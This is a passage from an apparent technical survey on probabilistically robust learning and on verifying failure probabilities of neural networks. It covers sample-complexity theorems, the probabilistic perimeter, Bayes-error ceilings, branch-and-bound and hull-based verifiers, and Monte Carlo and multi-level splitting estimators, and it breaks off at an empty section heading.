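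At tolerance ρ, a correctly labelled input passes if it lies at least a distance v from this boundary, where v is the cap distance from the previous section. Counting the closer inputs as failures has the same effect as moving both centres a distance v towards the boundary, so the failure rate becomes Φ(−(‖μ‖ − v)). At ρ = 0, v equals r in every dimension. For any fixed ρ above zero, v is about r·z/√d, so the gap between the failure rate and the ordinary error rate shrinks as d grows.

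With ‖μ‖ = 2, r = 1 and d = 3,072, the clean error is 2.3%. The failure rate is 2.5% at ρ = 1%, 2.9% at ρ = one in a billion, and 15.9% if every perturbation has to be harmless. Robey and colleagues call the jump from 2.9% to 15.9% a phase transition at ρ = 0. The change is discontinuous only as d goes to infinity, because for any fixed d the distance v approaches r continuously as ρ goes to zero. In one dimension, the failure rate at ρ = 1% is 15.4%.

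The same boundary is optimal at every tolerance, so this gap involves no loss of clean accuracy. The failure rate rises only because it includes correctly labelled inputs near the boundary. Clean accuracy does fall when the classes differ in size. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, the best boundary for clean inputs lies nearer the centre of the small class. Requiring worst-case robustness moves the optimal boundary nearer still and raises clean error from 1.2% to 1.9%. At ρ = 1% the boundary hardly moves, and clean error stays at 1.2%.

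The theorem compares only linear classifiers, and it keeps the L2 radius fixed while the dimension grows. Robey and colleagues prove the same 1/√d rate for a linear regression problem. In all their experiments, however, they use the L∞ norm with a fixed r. Uniform noise then moves an input towards a flat boundary with a standard deviation of r/√3 in any dimension, so the increase in error from requiring robustness at a given ρ does not vanish as the dimension grows. The increase from requiring worst-case robustness grows, because an attacker can move the input by up to r√d. Tolerating a few perturbations therefore still helps greatly in high dimensions.

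### How many examples a learner needs

A learner receives a sample of labelled examples and returns a classifier, which is compared with the best one in a hypothesis class, a fixed set of candidate classifiers such as all networks of one architecture. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed for the returned classifier's error on new inputs to be, with high probability, within η of the lowest error in the class. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, picks the candidate with the lowest loss on the sample. It fails when the class is so rich that some bad candidate is likely to fit the sample by chance.

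The VC dimension measures this richness as the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. For example, threshold classifiers on a line output 1 from some cut-off upwards. They can give a single point either label, but can never give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) restates the classic result that empirical risk minimization needs on the order of (VC + log(1/α))/η² examples, where α is the probability of an unlucky sample.

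For robust learning, the VC dimension in this formula has to be that of the pass/fail patterns, meaning the largest number of examples on which the candidates can produce every combination of passes and failures. Under the ordinary loss, this equals the VC dimension of the labels. Under a robust loss, whether a candidate passes at x depends on its labels throughout the ball around x, and the VC dimension of the patterns can be much larger than that of the labels.

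Robey and colleagues use this difference to separate the two kinds of robustness. For any threshold ρ₀ below one half, they construct a class whose sample complexity, with η held fixed, grows as log(1/ρ₀) at ρ = 0 but is constant for every ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. For ρ₀ = 1%, the construction uses eight centres, spaced so that the balls around them do not overlap. The correct label at each centre is 1. The class has 256 classifiers, one for each eight-bit string. Each classifier outputs 1 except on small patches of its own, where it outputs 0. Each bit corresponds to a centre, and the classifier has one patch in that centre's ball if the bit is 1. No patch fills more than 0.125% of a ball.

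At ρ = 0, one patch is enough to make a classifier fail at a centre, so the 256 classifiers produce all 256 pass/fail patterns on the eight centres. At ρ = 1% or more, the patches are too small to affect the loss, so all 256 classifiers have the same loss on every possible example. The theorem is correct, but the saving arises in a class where, at these values of ρ, it makes no difference which classifier the learner picks. The saving also grows slowly as ρ₀ shrinks. For ρ₀ = one in a billion, the recipe needs 31 centres, about four times as many as for 1%. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the result for ρ₀ up to 0.3, still as a claim that such a class exists.

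### A class with no proper learner

A proper learner must return a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. Ordinary neural network training is proper because it adjusts only the weights and so returns a network of the same architecture.

For worst-case robustness, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper learner, however large the sample, but that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper one. According to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), their bound on the sample size the improper learner needs grows roughly as the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension (the same measure with points and classifiers exchanged). The dual VC dimension can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension.

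Tolerating errors on a few perturbations does not remove the obstacle. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that, for every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the loss of Robey and colleagues. Their proof uses perturbations drawn uniformly from an ordinary norm ball.

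The construction again uses separate balls, small patches and one classifier for each bit string, but it adds a region to each ball. This region fills exactly a share ρ of the ball, and every classifier wrongly outputs 0 on it. Every classifier therefore already errs on the largest share allowed at every centre, and adding a patch of any size makes it fail there. The pass/fail patterns are now as rich as they were at ρ = 0. But the VC dimension is at most 1, because no pair of points can receive all four labellings. All classifiers agree outside the patches, two points in patches of the same classifier always get equal labels, and two points in patches of different classifiers never both get 0.

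The smallest case shows why a proper learner has to guess. Take three centres, A, B and C, and keep only the three classifiers that fail at exactly one of them. The input distribution is uniform on two of the centres, and the learner does not know which two. The classifier that fails at the third centre passes at both. After seeing one example, at A, the learner can reject the classifier that fails at A, but it cannot tell which of the other two is right. It picks the wrong one half the time, and that classifier fails on half of all inputs, so the expected loss is 1/4.

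Raman and colleagues extend this to 3m centres. Each classifier fails at m of them, each distribution is on 2m of them, and the learner gets a sample of size m. For some distribution, the learner's loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although one classifier in the class has zero loss. They then merge the classes for every m into one, altering each classifier so that it fails at all the centres built for other values of m. For this merged class, no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

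A majority vote would solve the case of three centres. Each extra patch belongs to a single classifier, so the vote outputs 0 only on the shared regions and stays within the tolerance everywhere. But the vote is not in the class, so a proper learner cannot return it.

The two theorems are compatible because each shows only that a class with a certain property exists. Robey and colleagues construct a class that becomes easy to learn once the tolerance reaches ρ₀, and Raman and colleagues construct, for each tolerance, a class that stays hard to learn. In their introduction, Robey and colleagues say that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, without limiting the claim to particular classes, but it cannot hold for every class. Neither construction resembles a neural network, so neither theorem can be used to predict how many images a real network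 needs.

The impossibility result also requires infinitely many possible perturbations. Raman and colleagues show that with K possible perturbations, empirical risk minimization works at any tolerance, with a sample size proportional to VC × ln K. This covers digital images, because their colour values are discrete. With r = 8/255, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can shift by 17 amounts, so K is at most 17 to the power 3,072 and ln K is about 8,700. Learning is possible in principle, but the guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning.

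### A slightly stricter benchmark, or a smoother loss

Raman and colleagues offer two ways around their own result. One changes the benchmark. The learner's classifier still has to meet tolerance ρ, but its loss is compared with the best loss in the class at a stricter tolerance ρ* < ρ. Minimizing the loss at ρ* on the sample then works for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples is, up to logarithms, at most of order

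VC / ((ρ − ρ*)² η²).

The proof places a third loss between the two. It is 0 while the share of harmful perturbations is at most ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at ρ. A tiny increase in that share can flip the original loss from 0 to 1 but changes this one only slightly, so with a large enough sample, its average is close to its expected value for all candidates at once.

In the three-centre example with ρ = 10%, either of two changes removes the choice that made the learner fail. Lowering the benchmark to 9% makes the task trivial, because the shared regions alone then make every classifier fail everywhere. Keeping the benchmark at 10% but requiring the learner to meet only 11% lets every classifier pass, provided the patches fill less than 1% of a ball.

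The bound on the sample size grows as the gap between the tolerances shrinks. For ρ = 10%, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 400 when the benchmark ρ* is 5% and 10,000 when it is 9%. When ρ* = 0, the factor is 1/ρ². The learner then minimizes the worst-case loss on its sample, and the guarantee holds for any perturbation distribution, even one unknown to the learner. For ρ = one in a billion, however, this factor is 10¹⁸. These are upper bounds, and the sample size actually needed may be much smaller, but they give no practical assurance about very rare failures.

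The other remedy keeps the benchmark and replaces the pass mark with a loss that changes gradually. Let q be the share of perturbations that cause an error at one input. Raman and colleagues prove that empirical risk minimization works for any loss that is a Lipschitz function of q, with a sample size that grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant. These losses include q itself, which is the average error over random perturbations, and min(q/ρ, 1), which becomes stricter as ρ shrinks. At ρ = 10%, an input with q = 5% has a loss of 0.5 under the second formula and 0 under the pass mark.

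Since min(q/ρ, 1) is never below the pass/fail loss, a low value guarantees a low failure rate at tolerance ρ. The converse fails in the hard class, where every classifier has q of at least ρ at every centre, so the smoother loss equals 1 for all of them. The learner succeeds by the formal definition because its loss matches the lowest in the class, but it cannot use this loss to identify which classifier meets the tolerance.

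### The probabilistic perimeter

Another defect of the pass mark is that it can leave a misclassified input unpenalized, as Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It Begins with a Boundary*. In the score of Robey and colleagues, an input passes if enough of its perturbations get the correct label, even if the input itself does not.

The threshold classifier from the first section shows how. Suppose it wrongly outputs 1 on the interval from 0.295 to 0.305. Clean accuracy then drops from 100% to 99%. But the interval fills only 5% of the range of perturbations around any input in it, so at ρ = 10% these inputs all pass, and ProbAcc remains 84%.

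Bungert and colleagues correct this by counting an input as a failure if it is misclassified or if too many of its perturbations are. The corrected risk splits into two parts:

Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ h(x) = y, but more than a share ρ of perturbations get a wrong label ].

The first part is the ordinary error rate. The second, called the probabilistic perimeter, is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie too close to a boundary. For the original threshold classifier, it is the 16% found earlier. With a smaller radius r, it is 2r(1 − 2ρ), and having three well-separated boundary points instead of one would triple it. In more dimensions, if the boundary is smooth, the perimeter divided by r approaches the boundary's length or surface area as r shrinks, weighted mainly by how densely the data lie beside it. Minimizing the corrected risk therefore trades errors against the size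 of the boundary.

The original method was motivated by the claim that changing ρ leads smoothly from ordinary training to worst-case training, and the correction matters for this claim too. Bungert and colleagues study it with the function min(q/ρ, 1), which Raman and colleagues found learnable. For losses of 0 and 1, this function equals the tail average that Robey and colleagues' training algorithm minimizes. As ρ grows without limit (values above 1 are allowed here), the robustness penalty vanishes and the corrected risk becomes the ordinary error rate. The original risk instead becomes zero for every classifier, so minimizing it does not favor accurate ones.

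Bungert and colleagues also prove that a best classifier exists with the gradual function. With the pass mark, they could prove this only for classifiers whose outputs can take any value between 0 and 1. In their example, two data points of different classes have overlapping balls. Classifiers that divide the overlap into ever finer stripes of the two labels can all achieve zero loss, but they approach a constant value between 0 and 1 there, which is not a yes-or-no classifier.

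As ρ goes to zero, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk under mild conditions, with or without the correction, but the classifiers that achieve it need not be robust. Suppose three data points lie on a line. The left one has label 0 and weight 40%, the middle one label 0 and weight 20%, and the right one label 1 and weight 40%. The middle point lies within r of the left one, and its ball overlaps the right one's ball. A classifier that outputs 1 on the whole right-hand ball and at the single middle point, and 0 elsewhere, misclassifies only the middle point. Its risk in the limit is 20%, the best possible. Random perturbations of the left point never land exactly on the middle one, but an attacker can move it there, so the classifier's worst-case risk is 60%. Bungert and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the perturbation distribution to give some weight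 to nearby data points.

Bungert and colleagues looked for misclassified CIFAR-10 images whose neighbours are mostly classified correctly. They found some, but for the vast majority of misclassified images, all 100 random perturbations were misclassified too. Training with the corrected risk did not clearly reduce the number of images with mostly correct neighbours. They attribute this to the algorithm, which estimates the tail average from a limited number of random perturbations.

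### Overlapping classes limit the score

No classifier can be perfectly accurate if the classes overlap, even with unlimited data. For example, some photographs are so blurred that people disagree about what they show, so any fixed answer will sometimes be wrong. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. It also limits the share of inputs that can be both correctly labelled and robust at tolerance ρ. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows that this upper limit rises with ρ and lies between the upper limits for worst-case robust accuracy and clean accuracy.

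Suppose that in the threshold example, a random 10% of inputs on each side of 0.5 carry the opposite label. Clean accuracy can then be at most 90%, and the robust scores found earlier fall in proportion, from 80% to 72% in the worst case and from 84% to 75.6% at ρ = 10%.

The strip of failing inputs around the boundary cannot be any narrower, whatever the classifier. If two inputs have different predictions and both are robust at tolerance ρ, then each label can fill at most a share ρ of a ball within the overlap of their two balls. The overlap is therefore at most 2ρ of a ball, which keeps the inputs apart. For uniform perturbations in an L∞ ball in d dimensions, Zhang and Sun conclude that a robust input of an optimal classifier has no differing prediction within a radius of

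r(1 − (2ρ)^(1/d)).

This distance is 0.08 in the one-dimensional example, as found earlier. For a CIFAR-10 image at ρ = 10%, it is about 0.05% of r, far less than one colour step. Such a small distance is useless as a guarantee against an attacker, but it also means that overlap between classes need not lower the score much below the highest possible clean accuracy.

Their estimates for individual datasets follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10 and a set of small clothing images, the ceiling at ρ = 10% was close to the ceiling for clean accuracy and more than 27% above the worst-case ceiling. On a two-dimensional artificial dataset with finely interleaved classes, it was close to the worst-case ceiling and more than 20% below the clean ceiling. When Zhang and Sun replaced each network's prediction with a majority vote over 100 random perturbations, the score rose in all twelve combinations of dataset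 and training method, by 1.58% on average.

The estimated ceilings are less certain than their ordering, because they depend on the probability of each label at each input, which must also be estimated. With r = 2/255 and ρ = 10%, the best CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Sun trained scored 90.63%, within 0.2% of their ceiling. Yet Robey and colleagues had already measured 91.45% at the same tolerance with a radius four times as large. Their score is slightly more lenient because it can pass misclassified images, but such images are rare. The estimated ceiling is therefore probably too low, and a network that reaches it may still have room to improve.

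## Computed proofs of a failure probability

The weights of a trained network are fixed numbers, so a program can use them to calculate bounds on a failure probability instead of estimating it from random runs. Most methods divide the possible inputs into safe parts, where the property is proved to always hold, unsafe parts, where it is proved to always fail, and an undecided remainder. If the safe parts hold 97% of the probability and the unsafe parts 1%, the failure probability lies between 1% and 3%. Subdividing the remainder narrows this range. The bounds need no confidence level because they don't depend on random samples.

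The threshold classifier mislabels 15% of the perturbed inputs around x = 0.43, which are uniform from 0.33 to 0.53. A program can bound this failure probability by repeatedly halving the interval that is still undecided. Cuts at 0.43, 0.48 and 0.505 leave two safe intervals with 75% of the probability, an unsafe one with 12.5% and an undecided one with 12.5%, so the failure probability lies between 12.5% and 25%. A fourth cut, at 0.4925, lowers the upper bound to 18.75%. Each further cut halves the undecided probability.

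Progress is much slower with more inputs. Cutting each side of a d-dimensional box into N pieces gives N^d small boxes, and a slanted boundary crosses on the order of N^(d−1) of them, so roughly 1/N of the volume stays undecided. Reducing the undecided volume to 1% takes on the order of a hundred boundary boxes in two dimensions and a hundred million in five. Good methods keep boxes large away from the boundary, but they still need small ones along it.

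### Proving that a whole box is safe

Deciding a box requires guaranteed bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the box. Interval arithmetic computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose two neurons both pass on a value x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5, so cutting a box into smaller ones tightens the bounds.

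CROWN, a worst-case verifier from 2018, keeps track of the inputs, so the two copies of x cancel. Let the margin m(x) be the score of the right class minus the score of a rival. CROWN finds two linear functions that enclose the margin throughout the box:

a·x + b ≤ m(x) ≤ a′·x + b′.

If the lower function is positive everywhere in the box, the rival never scores higher than the correct class there. If the upper function is negative everywhere in the box, the rival always scores higher and the box is unsafe. In all other cases the box stays undecided, even if every input in it is harmless.

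### Counting violations is harder than finding one

A worst-case verifier can stop at the first violation, but an exact failure probability depends on all of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that illustrate this difference. Each network encodes a logical formula. Its inputs stand for variables that are true (1) or false (0), its first output reaches 1 exactly when the formula is true, and a second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. Finding a violation requires finding one assignment that makes the formula true, while computing the share of 0/1 inputs that are violations requires counting all such assignments. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. The verification result is "violated" whether one assignment or a billion make the formula true,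 though the failure probability is a billion times higher in the second case.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) report in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that Marzari and colleagues proved this counting problem is #P-complete for neural networks with uniformly distributed inputs. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Counting can be this hard even when finding one solution is easy, as with logical formulas whose clauses each have two terms.

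Such results concern the hardest cases, and Boetius and colleagues point out that they do not determine which problems can be solved in practice. Users also rarely need the exact failure probability. A program that has to prove it is at most 5% can stop as soon as its upper bound falls to 5% or lower.

### PROVEN: one pair of linear functions

In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) kept the region whole. They took the lower and upper linear functions that CROWN computes for the ball around an input, and asked how often each is positive under random noise. Points in the ball where the lower function is positive are safe, points where the upper one is negative are unsafe, and the rest are undecided.

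These probabilities are easy to bound because the functions are linear. Under Gaussian noise, a·x + b is itself normally distributed. For other noise, a concentration inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray from its mean. Suppose each component of the perturbation is independent, has mean zero and lies between −r and r, and let c = a·x₀ + b be the value of the lower function at the unperturbed input, with c > 0. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

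failure probability ≤ exp(−c² / (2r²‖a‖₂²)).

This covers one rival class. Adding the bounds for all rivals covers the prediction as a whole.

A worst-case proof from the same function requires c to exceed r‖a‖₁. A proof that the failure probability is below 0.01% only requires c to reach about 4.3·r‖a‖₂. As noted earlier, ‖a‖₁ is about 44 times ‖a‖₂ for a typical CIFAR-10 direction, so the probabilistic proof should work at about ten times the radius if the linear functions stay the same.

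The gains that Weng and colleagues report are far smaller. At a failure probability of at most 0.01%, the radius they could certify exceeded CROWN's by up to 78.9% on small networks and up to 32.8% on large ones. This is probably because the functions move apart as r grows and c falls. PROVEN makes only the last step of a worst-case analysis probabilistic, so the functions must still enclose the network over the whole ball, including corners that random noise practically never reaches.

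The formulas added almost no computation, since they reuse numbers that CROWN has already computed. These gains are now mainly of historical interest, because later verifiers tighten CROWN's functions by optimization and by splitting the problem. The 99.99% is a lower bound on the share of harmless perturbations. Weng and colleagues call it a "confidence level", although their method takes no samples.

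### Bounding the share of bad pairs

Probabilistic Lipschitzness, the property of random close pairs from the first section, needs a different analysis. In 2019, Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm that combines two copies of the network into a single product network, a technique called self-composition. The algorithm starts from the pairs of outputs that break the Lipschitz bound and works backwards through the layers to the pairs of inputs that could have produced them. It returns a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contains every violating pair, along with many pairs that satisfy the bound.

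All pairs outside the polyhedra are proved safe, so if the polyhedra contain 3% of the probability of close pairs, the failure probability is at most 3%. This can be a large overestimate. The algorithm therefore draws random pairs inside each polyhedron, discards those that are more than r apart, runs the network on the rest and weights the results by the probability of the region. If one in ten close pairs inside the polyhedra violates the bound, the estimate drops to 0.3%. This method, called importance sampling, makes rare violations much easier to measure because it draws no samples from regions already proved safe.

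However, only the 3% would be proved. The algorithm compares the sampled estimate with the permitted share ε and returns true or false, without a confidence level to show how far off the estimate might be. Mangal and colleagues published the algorithm without experiments, while they were still implementing it.

The method that Mangal and colleagues implemented in 2020 does not use sampling. It assumes that the inputs come from a generative model, a network that turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into, for example, an image of a handwritten digit. The method divides the space of these random numbers into boxes, because the probability of a box is a simple product. The more usual approach of analysing each path through a program separately does not suit neural networks because they branch too often.

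For each box, their algorithm PROLIP computes its probability, encloses all the images the model can generate from the box, and calculates an upper limit on the classifier's Lipschitz constant among those images. If this limit is at most the required k, the box's probability counts towards the proof. A pair is covered only if both images lie in the same enclosure, so a full proof must also cover close pairs from different boxes. The guarantee applies to generated images, which may differ from those the classifier receives in use. Mangal and colleagues measured how much computation PROLIP needs on given boxes, but they only sketched the search that would choose the boxes and assemble a complete proof.

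### Refining the boxes that matter most

Boetius and colleagues turned the box method into a complete procedure by using branch and bound, the strategy behind the leading worst-case verifiers. The procedure starts with the whole input region as one box and with trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the failure probability. In each round it picks the undecided boxes with the most probability and runs CROWN on them. Every safe box lowers the upper bound, and every unsafe box raises the lower bound. It cuts the others in two for the next round.

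The choice of cut matters a great deal, so the program tries one for each input variable. It estimates how close each resulting half would be to being decided, using interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than CROWN, and keeps the most promising cut. The bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge if the program regularly cuts the longest side instead. Their fastest version lacks this guarantee, but the variant with it performs comparably. Even converging bounds may never show whether the failure probability is below 5% if it is exactly 5%. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the program does not account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities.

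The method can check statements that combine several probabilities, such as a fairness rule that a hiring network must accept disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for others. If the bounds are 41–44% for disadvantaged applicants and 48–50% for others, the ratio is at least 41/50, or 82%, so the rule holds and the program can stop. The input distribution must have a simple formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Independent variables and many mixtures meet this requirement. For correlated normal variables, the program adds a linear layer before the network to produce the correlated values from independent ones.

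The main robustness test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise crewless aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The new method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that divides the input space into polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides). Boetius and colleagues got the 33-minute figure from SpaceScanner's developers, who had used a more powerful computer, so the comparison if anything understates the gain.

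On a set of fairness tasks with two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, the program's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the older tool FairSquare. A new, harder set had tasks with up to eight inputs and networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer. The program solved seven of these eight tasks within an hour.

### Probabilistic hulls: cutting along the boundary

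Halving a box ignores where the decision boundary runs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use random samples to locate the boundary. They assume normally distributed inputs and call their boxes probabilistic hulls because the sides line up with the axes of that distribution.

The program takes the undecided hull with the most probability and runs the network on random points inside it. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it draws more and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points. The tree predicts a value through a series of tests such as "is input 3 below 0.2?", so each leaf corresponds to a box, and the cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN then checks each new box. The samples affect only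 where the program cuts, so an unlucky sample can slow the program but cannot make the bounds wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks, nine copies with a smooth activation function (tanh), and two networks that steer a rocket during landing. The rocket networks have nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. "Undecided" in the table is the gap between the upper and lower bounds, and the times are for parallel runs.

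| Networks | Inputs | Probabilistic hulls | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1.5–7.6% undecided, 47–386 s | ProbStar: 4.6–12.0%, 145–747 s |
| ACAS Xu, tanh copies | 5 | 1.4–7.8%, 60–1,339 s | Basic branch and bound: 1.6–23.2%, 1,020–1,800 s |
| Rocket landing | 9 | 7.9–65%, 13–34 s | ProbStar: 36–83%, 117–225 s |

ProbStar follows sets of inputs through the network and works only with ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged. ProbStar ran on a CPU and the hull method ran on a GPU, but the hull method was still faster on all nine ACAS Xu networks even when it ran without parallel computing.

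The hull method gave the tighter upper bound on the failure probability for all nine networks, and ProbStar gave the tighter lower bound for eight of them. For network 3-7, the hull method puts the failure probability between 0.01% and 7.6%, and ProbStar puts it between 0.23% and 8.8%. Both ranges are proven to contain the same probability, so a user could combine them into 0.23% to 7.6%.

The comparison with branch and bound is less informative. The baseline always halves the longest side, and it timed out after two hours on all nine original ACAS Xu networks. Li and colleagues did not run the version with tuned cuts, which took Boetius and colleagues 21 seconds on average on a different ACAS Xu task with uniform inputs. It is therefore unknown whether that version or Li and colleagues' method is faster on the same task. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations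 on network 1-6, and that network then gave the narrowest range of the nine.

These ranges are still wide for a safety argument. The experiments stopped once no single undecided hull held more than a set probability, which was 1 in 100,000 for ACAS Xu. On network 2-2, 6.75% of the probability remained undecided, so at least 6,750 hulls were left. None of the results shows a failure probability below 1%, and a claim of one in a billion would require an undecided share below one in a billion. The limit for the rocket networks was 100 times higher, so their ranges are wide because the experiments stopped earlier as well as because the networks have four more inputs.

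### What worst-case verifiers can now handle

Worst-case verification has come much further. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The largest network in that track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property, and α,β-CROWN often needed less than three seconds.

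The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Two small vision transformers, image networks built on the architecture of language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties (61.5%) within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's organisers had already removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is less reliable because the competition checks only counterexamples, not proofs, and ACT received ten penalties for faulty results on other benchmarks.

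None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a probability as an answer, and the scoring covers only the answers "holds" and "violated". But two of the tools, NNV and n2v, include a sampling method with probabilistic guarantees for networks that are too large for their other techniques.

A worst-case proof implies a failure probability of zero under any perturbation distribution, so the VGG16 results are stronger than any probabilistic bound for the same regions. The methods in this section are useful when some perturbations cause errors or when the worst-case verifier cannot finish.

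In those cases, the techniques that work for large networks are hard to reuse. Leading verifiers often split on a hidden neuron, treating its positive and negative cases separately, which avoids cutting along thousands of input dimensions. But the resulting pieces of the input region have slanted sides, which makes their probability hard to calculate. The probability of a box is easy to calculate, but in high dimensions it takes far too many boxes to follow a boundary.

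A worst-case proof for a smaller radius doesn't give a useful bound on the failure probability either, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image under uniform perturbations, even a proof out to 99% of r would leave almost all of the probability undecided. The region on one side of a plane, as in PROVEN, can contain nearly all of the ball, but only if the linear functions stay close to the network's output throughout the ball.

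## Estimating the failure probability around one input by sampling

To estimate the failure probability around one input, a tester draws random perturbations of that input, runs the network on each and counts the failures. Unlike a computed proof, this method does not have to follow the decision boundary. The number of runs needed depends on how rare failures are, not on how many inputs or weights the network has. The estimate holds only at a stated confidence level, because an unlucky sample can make a network look safer than it is.

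### Plain Monte Carlo and the 3/N rule

If k of N independent perturbations of one input cause failures, k/N estimates the failure probability p. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α. If p were any larger, so few failures would be even less likely. At x = 0.45, the threshold classifier fails on 25% of perturbations. A tester who sees 25 failures in 100 draws gets a 95% upper bound (α = 0.05) of about 33%.

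If there are no failures, the bound has a simple formula. The probability of N harmless draws in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≤ 3/N with 95% confidence.

Three hundred clean draws therefore bound p at 1%, a level that none of the proofs by Li and colleagues reached.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% only changes the 3 to 6.9, but bounding a smaller probability takes far more draws. A bound of 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million draws without a failure, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion. Webb and colleagues ran an image network with about 2 million weights on 5 million perturbations in roughly an hour. At that speed, the two bounds would take 36 minutes and 25 days, and a bound of 10⁻¹² would take 68 years. Newer hardware is faster, but a bound ten times smaller still takes ten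 times as long.

These sample sizes are enough only if no failure turns up. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/N. If the true failure probability is one in 3 million, there is only a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 3 million draws, so a tester who wants to show that p is below 10⁻⁶ should plan for more draws.

Estimating p takes more draws than bounding it. The standard error of k/N, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). Getting the standard error down to 10% of p therefore takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million for p = 10⁻⁶. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) argues for replacing plain sampling when failures are rare because the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

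### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues replaced simple Monte Carlo sampling with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. The basic idea comes from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. The method requires a score for how close each perturbation comes to causing a failure. For a classifier, the score is the highest output for any other class minus the output for the original class. It is negative while the label stays the same and reaches zero at the decision boundary.

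With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute their scores.
2. Set the level to the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Draw 10,000 copies at random from the survivors.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed ball or takes the score below the level.
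5. Go back to step 2 with the moved copies, until the level reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the fractions that survived each round. The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain, a random process in which each position depends only on the one before. They turn a crowd of duplicates back into a varied sample of the perturbations above the level. The rejection rule given here is for uniform perturbations. For other distributions, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also makes a step to a less likely perturbation less likely to be accepted. The program adjusts the step length so that it accepts about 23% of steps. (For text, a step could replace a word instead of shifting numbers.)

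Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the boundary is flat and 7.03 standard deviations from the input, so that one perturbation in a trillion crosses it. The top tenth of the first 10,000 draws get at least 1.28 standard deviations towards the boundary, so the first level is set there. Once the copies have moved, they represent the perturbations beyond 1.28, and the top tenth of these lie beyond 2.33, which becomes the second level. The next two levels are at about 3.09 and 3.72, and the twelfth is at the boundary, at 7.03. Each level contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1¹², or 10⁻¹².

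If the moves worked perfectly, each estimated fraction of one in ten would have a relative standard error of 3%, and the product of all twelve would have a relative standard error of about 10%. The twelve rounds take around 120 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would need 100 trillion for the same precision.

If no perturbation causes a failure, the basic algorithm never stops, because the level keeps rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore made the algorithm stop and return zero once its running estimate falls below a threshold. This works because the estimate can only fall. In one experiment they set the threshold at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

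### The collision-detection experiment

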